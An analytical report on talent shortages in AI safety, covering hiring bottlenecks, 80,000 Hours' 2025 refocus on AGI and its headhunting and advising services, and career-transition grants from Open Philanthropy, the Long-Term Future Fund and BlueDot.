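In late April 2026, Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gathered the public writing on hiring from about the previous three years and compared different kinds of work. The table adds a judgement on whether other professions could fill each gap.

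| Work | What was scarce | Could other professions supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers and research managers who can supervise juniors | Partly, from machine learning and research management |
| Information security | Specialists, especially for AI companies | Yes |
| Policy | Experienced political operators, and people who know both policy and the technology | Yes, subject to citizenship and location |
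| Finance and law | Less of a shortage | Yes, and organisations already hire this way |
| Programmes and field-building | Senior people who know the field well | Disputed |
| Grantmaking | People with good judgement and context, and managers to train them | Seldom so far |

Research had by far the most training. Zurek found that many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, but many of the about 2,000 fellows expected in 2026 were still quite junior. More fellowships would therefore do little to ease the shortage of supervisors, at least until the fellows become senior. Policy had perhaps 15 to 20 fellowships, which trained hundreds of people a year, but Zurek found almost no public data on what policy organisations needed. The most thorough source dated from 2023, before much of the current policy work existed.

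In operations, the need for AI safety knowledge varied with the job. An accountant can start with none, but someone running a fellowship has to know which research is promising and whom to ask about it, so employers tended to look for candidates within the field. For senior posts they wanted both experience and commitment to the mission, and Zurek's impression was that most candidates had only one of the two. Some vacancies drew hundreds of applications, but the employer was willing to hire almost none of the applicants.

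Zurek also wrote that there were close to no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, Zurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no job title and have no obvious place to gather. That is a much weaker claim, and a good headhunter could work on that problem. Another reader disputed even the weaker claim, pointing out that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of organising experience and that many of their networks are on LinkedIn.

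In grantmaking, too, a shortage of senior people limited the number of juniors, even though juniors could do the job. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving told applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that it regularly hired fewer people than planned. One reader asked why it did not hire bright young people, since a former employee had said that the job called for relatively senior people, perhaps with six years' experience. The reply was that it often did hire young people. Several generalists had joined straight from university and directed large sums within 18 months, but the organisation could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers.

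A governance grantmaker who could have filled the gap with experienced outsiders often chose not to. The grantmaker told Zurek that such hires did not always work out, and that it was usually a better bet to hire a committed young person and give them time to learn. The grantmaker had also started young, which may have coloured the advice.

Zurek's review is the best single comparison of these jobs, but it adds less independent evidence than its length suggests. Zurek says it relies heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd, and on Coefficient Giving's staff for the part about grantmaking. The review cites BlueDot as confirming MATS on the need for senior researchers, but both organisations train people for the field and probably spoke to some of the same employers.

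### Were the entry programmes built for researchers?

In 2025 a critic of the field's training argued that its entry programmes were over-optimised for researchers. There were more than 20 full-time fellowships, and the critic knew of only three for anyone else. The argument ran roughly like this:

1. Research fellowships are the most visible way into the field, so people who want to help try to become researchers.
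2. The fellowships turn away at least 95% of applicants, and they choose on research ability.
3. Former fellows have proved their commitment, so employers also prefer them for management, policy and communications jobs.
4. Many of those jobs therefore go to people working in their second-best skill, while somebody with ten years in management looks uncommitted.

If this is right, the field was short of managers partly because it had required them to pass a research test. Recruiting experienced managers would then help even if nobody expected AGI for decades.

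The argument relied on Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, in which 25 leaders rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over five years. Leadership and strategy rated highest, at 6.8 out of 7, and technical skills generally rated lower. But the question was about the whole effective altruism movement, which also works on global health and animal welfare. The organisers had also chosen attendees with a focus on branding and funding, so it is unsurprising that they valued communicators. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what an AI safety laboratory would want.

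In the same survey, the typical leader valued a senior hire at four to five times a junior one, which bears on the worked example. Senior staff are rarely paid that much more, so by this valuation experienced recruits would be the better choice even at two or three times the cost. Here too the respondents were a poor match for AI safety employers, and several found the questions on the value of a hire too difficult. Senior hires also need not come from outside the field.

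The best reply to the critic came from somebody who had done a lot of hiring. This person would choose a former research fellow who had drifted into management over a business-school graduate with years of managing in technology. They argued that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, but a manager without technical training may never understand enough to decide which research matters. A former civil servant who had tried and failed to teach mathematics to non-technical staff agreed, and the critic conceded the point.

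The argument is a good one for managing research, but it doesn't apply to lobbying or payroll. Of 349 leadership jobs on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026, about 9% were tagged for research skills, compared with 43% of all AI safety postings. The tags record only the main skills for each job, so many of these leaders may still have needed to understand research. Even so, the field trains nearly everyone as a researcher, while most of its leadership postings did not list research as a main skill.

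### From "experienced" to "from another profession"

Recruiters who cited these findings still had to explain why a demand for experience was a reason to bring in people from outside the field. The closest thing to a direct test is *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, a 2026 study based on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from field-building and governance organisations. Its interviewers were trying to move into the field as generalists, and said that this biased them towards finding a gap.

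Most interviewees said they would like to hire outsiders for operations and programmes, but in practice they hired through personal connections, promoted researchers, or took people from past fellowships. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety background to handle relations with other institutions. It reported that this person learned enough in weeks and did very well, though a single case doesn't show how often such hires would work.

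People disagreed mostly about whether an outsider could learn the field's context in weeks. Several interviewees thought a competent senior person could pick up the necessary context quickly, whereas professional judgement takes years, which would make outsiders the obvious choice. One interviewee thought a strong project manager without research-related context would struggle as a research manager, while another thought such a person would acquire it in weeks. A commenter who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn the context in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. The commenter also warned that an outsider who never learns to think about the field's strategy can't be promoted very far, and that another organisation may later hire them into a job that requires this skill.

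Mentoring is the field's scarcest resource. An experienced outsider who joins a research team will need some mentoring at first and be able to provide it only later, so recruiting ten of them does not immediately produce ten supervisors. They should need less mentoring than ten students would, and they may be ready to supervise others sooner. A security engineer or a former congressional aide could be useful from the first week on work that nobody else in the office knows how to do.

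Employers also disagreed about what to check for. Some in the generalist study looked first for commitment to the mission, because they thought skills and context could come later. Others looked first for professional competence, and thought that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries had already shown enough commitment. The first group would expect outsiders to make poor decisions when the mission was at stake, while the second would expect insiders to do the job badly. Following both kinds of hire for a year or two could test these expectations, but the study found no one who had done so systematically.

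## What did 80,000 Hours change in 2025, and why?

Few organisations were better placed than 80,000 Hours to help employers who were willing to hire experienced outsiders find them. In 2024 its website had 6.6 million visits, its job board listed about 5,500 vacancies, and it received more than 9,000 applications for a call with an adviser. Its advice was for anyone who wanted to do good with their career, so it covered global health, factory farming, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but the effort it put into them varied by year and by programme. Of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024, only about 12 were about AI and how it might transform society.

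Niel Bowerman became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024, after a long period of interim leadership. The organisation later wrote that the leadership changes had made ambitious plans difficult, and that it developed its strategic focus once he had brought some stability. It announced that focus in March 2025.

### The announcement

80,000 Hours gave three reasons for putting its "proactive effort" into the transition to AGI:

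- It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.
- It thought people could still influence how AGI turned out, because the laws and norms were not yet in place.
- It thought it could help more people to act before that chance passed.

Bowerman explained in the comments that the organisation was using Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, a system that does as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A reader, David Mathers, objected to one piece of evidence for the 2030 date, a public forecast on the website Metaculus. He pointed out that a system could meet the forecast's criteria by passing a few tests and assembling a complicated model car, yet still be unable to replace an office worker. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a "mediocre proxy"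 and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

80,000 Hours also set four goals for 2025. The first was for staff to develop deeper views about the biggest risks and how to reduce them, and the second was to explain to the public why and how to help. The third was to connect people with useful jobs by expanding headhunting, approaching promising people directly and drawing more attention to important vacancies on the job board. The fourth was to change the organisation's culture so that it worked faster, automated what it could and hired more people, especially to produce content.

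80,000 Hours would keep its articles and podcasts on other causes online, though perhaps less prominently. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and it told readers to expect no new articles on them for the foreseeable future. It would judge new pieces by how much they would help AI go better. Work on biosecurity could qualify, for example, because AI might increase the risk of a pandemic. 80,000 Hours also went ahead with a new Penguin Random House edition of its general career guide, partly because the text was nearly ready.

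80,000 Hours said the change was not that big in other respects. It would still help people use their careers to do good, rank AI first, and choose its priorities by asking what would do the most good overall. It also said that not everyone who wanted to have a large impact should work on AI.

In April, Bowerman set out tentative plans for each programme:

| Programme | Before the announcement | Plan in April 2025 |
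|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About 40% of episodes on AI over two years | About 80% |
| Website | Articles on many causes | New articles only if they help AGI go well |
| Advice calls | Already favoured people interested in its top problems, especially AI | Little change, but a higher bar for people not mainly interested in AI |
| Job board | Jobs in many causes | A higher bar for jobs outside AI, and more automated selection of them |
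| Headhunting | Already focused on AI | No change of focus |

The biggest changes were to the podcast and the website, which reach hundreds of thousands of people. Advising and headhunting, which work with people one at a time, had mostly shifted their focus to AI already. The headhunters had done so simply because they lacked the capacity to cover other areas too.

### Where age and experience came in

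The announcement narrowed the range of causes 80,000 Hours worked on. It did not mention age or years of experience, and a 20-year-old who wanted to work on AI was as welcome as before. People of any age who wanted to work on something else lost out.

80,000 Hours' plan to expand headhunting and approach people directly favoured experienced recruits, because headhunters fill current vacancies and most employers in the field wanted at least a few years of relevant experience. Its advisers also began offering calls to "talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon", a description that would fit a strong graduate but better fits a security engineer.

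Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, wrote in reply to a critic that the organisation also hoped its new message would appeal to older people who had been less drawn to its previous messaging and might respond more to urgency. This was one of several considerations, and Koehler raised it to explain how new readers might make up for the loss of old ones.

Other decisions were aimed at students. In 2025 the marketing team planned to reach more Chinese students in English-speaking countries. In a strategy document published in May, 80,000 Hours (2026) gives the typical age range of its audience as 18 to 45. It assumes that older people can often contribute sooner, and that younger people are more willing to change careers and do unusual things. Its website is aimed mostly at the younger end of the range, while its career services, including advising, headhunting and the job board,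 are meant to cover all of it.

The same month, 80,000 Hours' advertisement for new advisers, *Open position*, listed "reaching more senior audiences" among the new approaches the team wanted to try. So more than a year after the announcement, recruiting senior people through advice calls was still at an early stage.

Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's founders, argued for giving different advice to people of different ages. In May 2026 he described three scenarios to Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He said that a senior government official and a new graduate should time their efforts differently because they have very different amounts of influence, and that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. On this view, an organisation can take short timelines seriously and still advise some students to spend years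 building skills.

### Headhunting before and after automation

Timelines were one reason 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service in 2023, well before the 2025 announcement. It had paused the service in January 2021. The service was narrower than ordinary headhunting because it left hiring managers to persuade and assess the people on its lists. In 2023 it carried out 98 searches and sent 1,416 names, an average of about 14 per search. In 2024 it carried out 129 searches and sent 3,960 names, an average of about 31.

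By its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours had carried out 491 searches since the restart and knew of 24 placements in which a search had made some counterfactual difference, or about one for every 20 searches. The true rate may be higher, because more than half of the searches took place in 2025 and some of those employers were probably still hiring.

The effect of each search is harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours described 15 cases from 2025 in which it thought the job would probably have gone unfilled without the search. In each case, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person hired, and that person had not applied by another route. This is good evidence that the search led to that particular hire, but weaker evidence that the job would have stayed empty, since the employer might have found somebody almost as good a month later.

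Until 2025, each search took a staff member two to five hours. In late April, 80,000 Hours launched an automated version. The hiring manager filled in a form, a language model produced a list, and a person checked it before sending it. The whole process took as little as five minutes of staff time. The team delivered 100 searches between April and June, up from its previous quarterly record of 47. It could comfortably produce 10 to 20 lists a week, and said that the main limit was now the number of worthwhile jobs. It also said it was very unsure whether the automated lists were as good as the old ones.

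By the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours had moved its development work from fully automated candidate searches to searches that a person leads with help from AI. Its *Half-year update* (2026) explains that a few excellent searches on behalf of the best organisations were worth more than many good ones. The team expected the lessons to improve the automated version too. It also scaled back searches in the last quarter of 2025 in order to hire, but still counted 647 "strong new leads", meaning people whom a hiring manager contacted and had not known about before.

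80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a job advertisement from August 2026, describes how a search worked by then. A headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads their comments on a first list. The headhunter uses a language model to write and adjust the criteria for judging candidates, then reviews the 100 to 300 people who score best and picks those worth sending. This takes two to five hours, as long as it did before automation, but the software now first searches a database of more than 16,000 people, which a headhunter could not do by hand in that time.

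Results seem to have improved. In the previous quarter the team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers had contacted its suggested candidates more than 2,000 times. That was roughly three times the usual number, according to De Santis in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*. The service had helped to place more than 40 people since the start of 2025, but it is unclear whether that total uses the same counterfactual test as the earlier 24. Both the total and the quarterly figures come from recruitment notices, where 80,000 Hours had an incentive to present the service as busy and successful.

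Employers were now asking for more searches than the team could handle. At two to five hours each, 187 searches would take about 370 to 940 hours a quarter, which is roughly the full-time work of one to two people. The team was looking for up to two more headhunters.

A larger problem was that the database was incomplete. De Santis wrote that about half of the people employers eventually hired for these jobs had never been in it, so even a perfect search would have missed them. Experienced people outside the field are probably the hardest to add, since they have had the least reason to apply for an advice call or a fellowship. 80,000 Hours was hiring someone to find new sources of candidates, partly through partnerships with fellowships, but those partnerships would mostly add people who had already found the field.

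The headhunting service was well suited to recruiting mid-career professionals, but its published results do not show how many it recruited, because they do not include successful candidates' ages or years of work experience.

### Advice calls and the job board

Applications to 80,000 Hours for advice rose from 5,663 in 2022 to 9,444 in 2024, while the number of calls fell from 1,423 to 1,317. There was about one call for every four applications in 2022 and one for every seven in 2024. In 2025 80,000 Hours raised its bar for offering calls again, which it said cut calls by about 20%, though it also began to approach people who had not applied. Its advisers aimed to hold roughly 300 calls in the first three months of 2026, a rate of about 1,200 a year.

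By May 2026, most of those calls were about AI safety, with a smaller share on biosecurity, nuclear risk and other subjects. 80,000 Hours wanted up to three more advisers, who would each hold 10 to 12 conversations a week. Some might also manage small grants for people whose career moves were held up by a lack of money.

People whom the advisers turned down could talk to a chatbot. It began in late 2025 as a trial version that helped people prepare for calls and search for jobs, and by September 2026 anyone could use it without applying. Addison, Luca and Cheng (2026), in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, reported an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 from 911 responses. Calls with human advisers had averaged 6.03 in 2024. The two scores are not really comparable, because the request for a rating appears after the chatbot's fourth message. The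 chatbot's average therefore excludes anyone who gave up sooner, and few of the rest can have acted on the advice yet.

The chatbot may also help fill gaps in the headhunting database, since users can choose to add what they tell the chatbot about themselves to the database. Addison and colleagues noted that a detailed account of someone's goals is much easier to match to a job than a LinkedIn profile. They also warned that the chatbot sometimes expressed more or less confidence than it should, and advised users to discuss its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

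Over the two years before the 2025 review, 80,000 Hours more than halved the hours it spent running its job board and doubled clicks through to vacancies. After the announcement, it began to highlight the AI roles it thought most important. Conor Barnes, who works on the board, said the higher bar would mostly affect jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The team would still list good jobs in those areas, but would spend less time looking for them and rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell.

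80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job or another opportunity through its job board in 2024. A later survey of 91 organisations found about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. The organisations' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, although they were getting more weak applicants from the board than before.

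The board therefore had far more placements than headhunting did. But someone who found a job on the board might well have seen it elsewhere, whereas 80,000 Hours counted a headhunting placement in its 2025 review only if the search appeared to have made a difference. The board's totals also include fellowships, scholarships and volunteer positions, many of which suit students better than mid-career professionals.

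### The objections, and how the staff replied

The announcement drew a long public discussion, and the most popular objection was that effective altruism would lose a broad entry point. In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved. One commenter, Rockwell, wrote that newer and smaller projects could not replace 80,000 Hours' reputation and audience in the short term, and wanted it to launch the AI work under a separate name.

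Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation had considered a separate website and might still create one. The harder question, Fenwick said, was what to do with its existing staff and site, which did not reflect how urgent it thought AI was. Asked later about spinning off the work on other causes, Fenwick said that the organisation had no separate part to spin off. The general career guide and the articles on other problems would remain.

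Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said that his group had always encouraged people who finished its introductory programme to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours. He said the group would probably now stop, because it had presented the calls as advice on every cause. Staff suggested offering students a choice of advice services, including Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. The change made university groups less likely to refer students to 80,000 Hours, mainly those who had not settled on AI.

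A narrower entry point might even bring fewer people into AI safety. Romain Barbe, who had translated the career guide into French, discovered effective altruism while looking for general advice on doing good, and only later came to see existential risk as a top priority. He was fairly sure he would have skipped a website about AI. Koehler replied that the site would keep its general framing around careers that do good, and would test different versions on readers. In another reply, Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink but thought the change could still do more good overall, because some careers have so much more impact than others.

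Visits to the website fell in 2025, but 80,000 Hours attributed this mainly to a cut in marketing, which it had made because its advertisements were not attracting promising people cheaply enough. The cut makes it hard to tell from traffic figures whether the focus on AI also put readers off.

Håkon Harnes wrote that if AI became impressive but levelled off before becoming transformative, the bet could damage 80,000 Hours' credibility for years. Koehler shared this worry, and said the organisation would be open about its uncertainty and would warn people when a career plan depended on fast progress. Koehler added that slow progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world. Another commenter, Siebe Rozendal, thought people were neglecting the possibility that 80,000 Hours would gain credibility if it turned out to be right.

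Geoffrey Miller objected from the other direction. He saw no credible way for AGI to go well, and thought that 80,000 Hours had already done harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies in the hope of making them safer. If he is right, sending experienced engineers would be worse, because they would be more useful to the companies. Koehler answered that staff were much less pessimistic than Miller. Working out how to pause AI development would count as helping AGI go well, but Koehler doubted that the whole world would agree to stop.

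80,000 Hours gave its weakest answer to the objection about changing course. It had said it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for abandoning the strategy and was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it did not say what those signs were. One commenter asked when it would identify them and whether it would publish the list. Another proposed a public commitment to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if AI failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. Neither had received a reply in the discussion by early April 2025.

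### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours said on its website that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The current version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* refers instead to "the next decade". According to a footnote, the organisation still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thinks it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period a probability of more than half.

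The strategy stayed the same, which is reasonable as far as the choice of cause is concerned. If AI is the most important problem, a delay of a few years does not make it less important than malaria or factory farming, and the delay may allow more time to influence laws. The case for preferring experienced recruits depends much more on when AGI arrives. On the revised forecast, a student who began four years of training in January 2026 would more likely than not finish before then.

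Forecasters outside the organisation had also pushed their dates back during 2025, and several brought them forward again in 2026. The May 2026 strategy document says only that AI will probably be able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks by 2040, "and potentially much sooner". 80,000 Hours chose that cautious wording so the document would not go out of date, and warned readers not to take it as its current forecast. The document describes the organisation's focus more precisely than in 2025, naming power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological risks that AI makes worse.

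Meanwhile the organisation grew from the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors in 2024 to 50 staff in early 2026, 12 of them in career services. In May, Koehler wrote that the organisation was trying to expand significantly and that a shortage of staff was one of its biggest constraints.

In November 2026, the menus on the 80,000 Hours website still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the "core problems", alongside loss of control over AI. The chatbot will also help people look for jobs in animal welfare, according to Addison, but it brings up AI safety with those who ask which cause to choose.

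## How do career-transition grants work?

Career-transition grants cover living costs for people who need time, for example six months, to study, try a project and meet employers before they start a new job. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot Impact have all made these grants, on quite different terms.

### Open Philanthropy's programme

Open Philanthropy launched its programme in 2020, mainly to pay for graduate study by people early in their careers. Its *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* records about $1.8 million over two years for the February 2021 round. A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended another $4.8 million on the same basis.

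When Open Philanthropy widened the programme in December 2023, it gave no argument about timelines, but most of the experienced applicants in its hypothetical examples needed only a few months. A former senior machine-learning engineer would spend six months studying and looking into career options, a management consultant would spend three months exploring and applying for jobs, and a software engineer would spend three months gaining certificates in information security.

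That same month, *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) described twelve kinds of people the programme might fund, most of them well into a career. They included a hardware engineer at a leading chip company, a policy professional with years in Washington, and someone with at least ten years' experience and excellent management skills. Hazell drew partly on conversations with governance experts about which skills were scarce. That scarcity is a reason to recruit experienced people however far away AGI is.

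It is hard to tell whether the programme grew after the change. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy reported a total of $6.7 million for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*, updated that June, lists $7.5 million for 2022 to 2025. The difference of about $760,000 presumably reflects grants from early 2025 and does not suggest a surge. Neither total is broken down by age or experience, and it is unclear whether they include the February 2022 round. If they do, that round accounts for most of the spending.

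Applicants for Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a CV, a short budget and any university transcripts. People in any country can apply, and the funder aims to reply within six weeks. The funder looks for applicants who have thought carefully about how their plan might reduce catastrophic risks, even if the plan is unlikely to work out.

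### The Long-Term Future Fund's upskilling grants

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and made small grants, many of them to individuals. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. Most of the fund's managers had other jobs. Around 2019, the fund started making "upskilling" grants, which pay people while they learn skills for a new kind of work, and it made many more of them from around 2022.

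The grants varied widely in size. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) listed the fund's awards from January 2022 to April 2023, when it paid out $12.2 million in 327 grants of all kinds. One person received $2,000 for a course and exam in computer security testing. A mathematician received $5,300 to study machine learning for three months, and someone else received $50,000 for six months of self-study and joint work with AI safety researchers.

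For new grantees, the managers often started from about 70% of what the person would earn in industry. They wanted to pay enough to keep talented people from taking industry jobs, but not so much that the grants attracted people mainly after easy money. One manager thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

Upskilling grants became harder to get, though the fund never announced that it was giving them up. At the end of 2022 it raised its standard because there was less money for work on the long-term future. The new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 it also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still met its standard, at first without telling the applicants.

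By late 2024, a professional with no research record would probably have found it harder to compete for a grant than in early 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes nine lightly fictionalised applications that the fund's managers narrowly accepted or rejected. None was from a newcomer who simply wanted funding to learn. One applicant for a $60,000 stipend to do six months of safety research, for example, had already published at major machine-learning venues. The examples cover only borderline cases, so an outstanding beginner might still have been funded easily.

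In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they thought their other work was more valuable, and that other funders now made many career-transition grants. Grants to individuals could also be legally complicated for the charity that housed the fund. EA Funds, the fund's parent, opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from individuals but is mainly interested in new projects and organisations. EA Funds thinks the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants, but too few organisations to employ the people who come out of them.

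### How BlueDot's grants work

BlueDot's programme came after the main changes of 2023 to 2025. In March 2026, BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge* still described the grants as "in development". By mid-April, Impactpool's *BlueDot Impact*, a profile on a jobs website, listed them among the organisation's activities. BlueDot was taking proposals by the end of that month, so the programme probably opened between mid-March and late April 2026.

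In April, BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* limited eligibility to active members of its community and people who had taken or taught its courses. BlueDot asked for a proposal of one or two pages and told applicants not to plan on "six months alone with a laptop". By November anyone could apply, which made the grants much more useful for bringing in people from other professions, though applicants had to supply more evidence.

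The November terms in BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* set no minimum number of years' experience. Applicants must be ready to work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity, and must have recently done something that suggests they can. The best evidence is work in the field itself, but strong similar work elsewhere can also count. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries, including India and China, which rules out engineers living there.

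The process has five steps:

1. The applicant fills in a form, which takes about 45 minutes. It covers recent work, the plan and its milestones, the budget, and how the work could eventually reduce catastrophic risks.
2. BlueDot checks that this is the right kind of grant. It sends requests below $20,000 to its Rapid Grants programme, and usually considers new organisations for a Seed Grant.
3. If the application is promising, staff may look at a work sample, ask a follow-up question, consult an expert or contact a referee.
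4. They interview selected applicants about the biggest remaining doubts.
5. If they approve the grant, they agree its size, length and any milestones with the applicant, then arrange payment.

A decision takes about two weeks. Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000, and recipients can't hold even a part-time job during the grant. They send a short update every week and have regular check-ins with BlueDot, where they may jointly decide to change or narrow the plan. At the end they write a short report. Anyone who finds a full-time job early returns the unspent money.

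BlueDot generally will not pay for a Master's or a PhD, because it thinks neither is the most direct way into useful work for most people. This is the sharpest difference from Open Philanthropy, which expected graduate study to remain a large part of its programme. The rule fits fast absorption very well, but BlueDot's stated reason for it does not mention when AGI will arrive.

According to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, the organisation had awarded $5.3 million in 84 career-transition grants by late November 2026, or about $63,000 each. Its Rapid Grants averaged about $3,200. If the career-transition programme began that spring, BlueDot's monthly spending on career transitions was more than three times Open Philanthropy's between 2022 and 2024.

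In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would assess applications to its own programme jointly with BlueDot, but would make the final decisions itself. People who applied to both programmes in those weeks therefore did not get two fully independent opinions. It is unclear whether BlueDot's total includes any grants from the joint assessment.

BlueDot and EA Funds disagree about what the field lacks. BlueDot wrote in March that the biggest bottleneck was getting the right people to commit fully, while EA Funds said in August that it was organisations. Each named the problem that its own new programme was meant to solve. Employers' comments about supervision support EA Funds' view, at least for research, because a grant can prepare an engineer for a job but can't provide a senior colleague with time to train them. Recipients who can already work alone, or who start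 an organisation, would avoid this problem.

### A budget for six months

An engineer earning $180,000 a year who resigns and spends six months moving into AI safety would receive $63,000 from a grant set at 70% of salary. That matches BlueDot's average grant, but BlueDot does not say that it uses the 70% rule, so this example does not predict what it would offer. The living costs below are also assumed.

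| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary given up over six months | $90,000 |
| Grant at 70% of that salary | $63,000 |
| Value of the grant as ordinary pay, if self-employment costs 20 to 40% more | $45,000 to $52,500 |
| Loss over the six months | $37,500 to $45,000 |
| Living costs for three more months if no job follows | $18,000 |
| Total cost to the engineer if no job follows | $55,500 to $63,000 |

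The grant makes the move possible for someone with moderate savings, but it leaves much of the risk with them. They must return the remaining money if they find a job in month four, and they have no promise of more if they are still looking in month nine. The engineer may also lose unvested shares and progress toward promotion, and the new job may pay less than the old one. A 23-year-old with no mortgage or children could live on far less, so the same grant would support them for longer.

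Experienced people aren't necessarily expensive to fund, though. Six months of an engineer's living costs can be less than the cost of the long training a student needs. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's borderline applications in 2024 was for three years of doctoral work at $175,000, nearly three times the engineer's grant. Universities fund many doctoral students, however, so the engineer won't always cost the funder less.

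### Where some recipients went

Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change careers. An Open Philanthropy grant let her leave her job, spend a summer studying and take a Master's in machine learning at University College London. After an internship at Berkeley, where she worked on a widely used test of how easily people can get around a model's safeguards, she joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute. She has worked there for two years and now looks for signs of misalignment in leading AI models.

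Bryce Cai had co-founded a start-up that made computational biology tools easier to use. He received a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety, and planned to work through introductory research projects. Instead he took an internship at SecureBio, where he built a test of how well AI agents can design proteins. SecureBio then hired him full-time.

Robi Rahman, who had previously worked in chemical engineering, used a grant for four months of part-time study and internships while finishing a Master's in data science. He was then a data scientist at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, from 2023 to 2025, and now works on technical governance at MIRI.

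These are good outcomes, but Coefficient Giving chose which stories to publish, and people who spent their grant and went back to their old profession are unlikely to appear among them. Souly and Rahman are also not clear examples of mid-career recruitment. Both had work experience, but they took Master's degrees on the way, as a younger student might. Souly's case in particular raises doubts about BlueDot's rule, because Open Philanthropy paid for a degree that BlueDot would usually refuse to fund.

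### Do the grants change what people do?

Neither Coefficient Giving nor BlueDot has published the share of all its recipients who went on to work in AI safety. In 2023, a reader asked the Long-Term Future Fund what fraction of its upskilling grantees were doing useful work some years later, and a manager replied that the fund had published nothing on this. The managers' informal checks suggested that the grants often sped up grantees' progress, and they hoped to share firmer results within months. They don't seem to have published any before the fund closed.

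The closest thing to an independent check is older and covers a wider range of grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up 23 of the fund's grants at least two years after they were made. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, six had gone worse, and there was too little information to judge the other six. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, but in the table it is 48% by number of grants and about 40% by money. Excluding the six unknowns, 65% of the grants succeeded.

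The review relied mostly on brief web searches, and the grants it covered included a YouTube channel and a community centre in Moscow, so it can't provide a success rate for career changers. It did find that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. That supports asking for work samples, as BlueDot does, but is less encouraging for an accomplished professional who has never tried research.

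Funders sometimes count career changes when the money goes to organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (August 2026) announced $13.1 million for 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers in many causes. The call focused partly on mid-career and senior professionals because much of the existing support was for students. Coefficient Giving judged the effective altruism career-advice programmes among these organisations by how many career changes they could bring about for their budget, but it found that applicants tracked outcomes in very different ways, so these estimates are uncertain.

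A high success rate would still leave open how many recipients would have moved without a grant. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $63,000, at a total cost of $6.3 million, and 60 of the recipients end up working in AI safety. The cost of each additional person depends almost entirely on a number that nobody has measured:

| Recipients who would have moved anyway | Additional people | Cost per additional person |
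|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | $158,000 |
| 45 | 15 | $420,000 |
| 55 | 5 | $1,260,000 |

There are good reasons to worry that some grant recipients would have changed careers without the money. BlueDot looks for "evidence that you are already moving", and people who have it are the most likely to move without help. Souly, Cai and Rahman had all decided to change direction before they received their grants. A well-paid engineer may also have savings, so the grant would partly replace money they would have spent themselves. Selecting for commitment raises the share of recipients who succeed, but probably also the share who would have succeeded anyway.

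The best reply is that a grant can be worthwhile even if it only speeds people up. Cai estimated that his move would have taken several months longer without his grant. If the 45 people in the middle row each started four months sooner, the field would gain 15 years of work. The 15 additional people would provide 45 years if each worked for three years before the deadline, so the faster starts would add a third to that total. Starting sooner matters most if timelines are short, because those months might otherwise be lost altogether.

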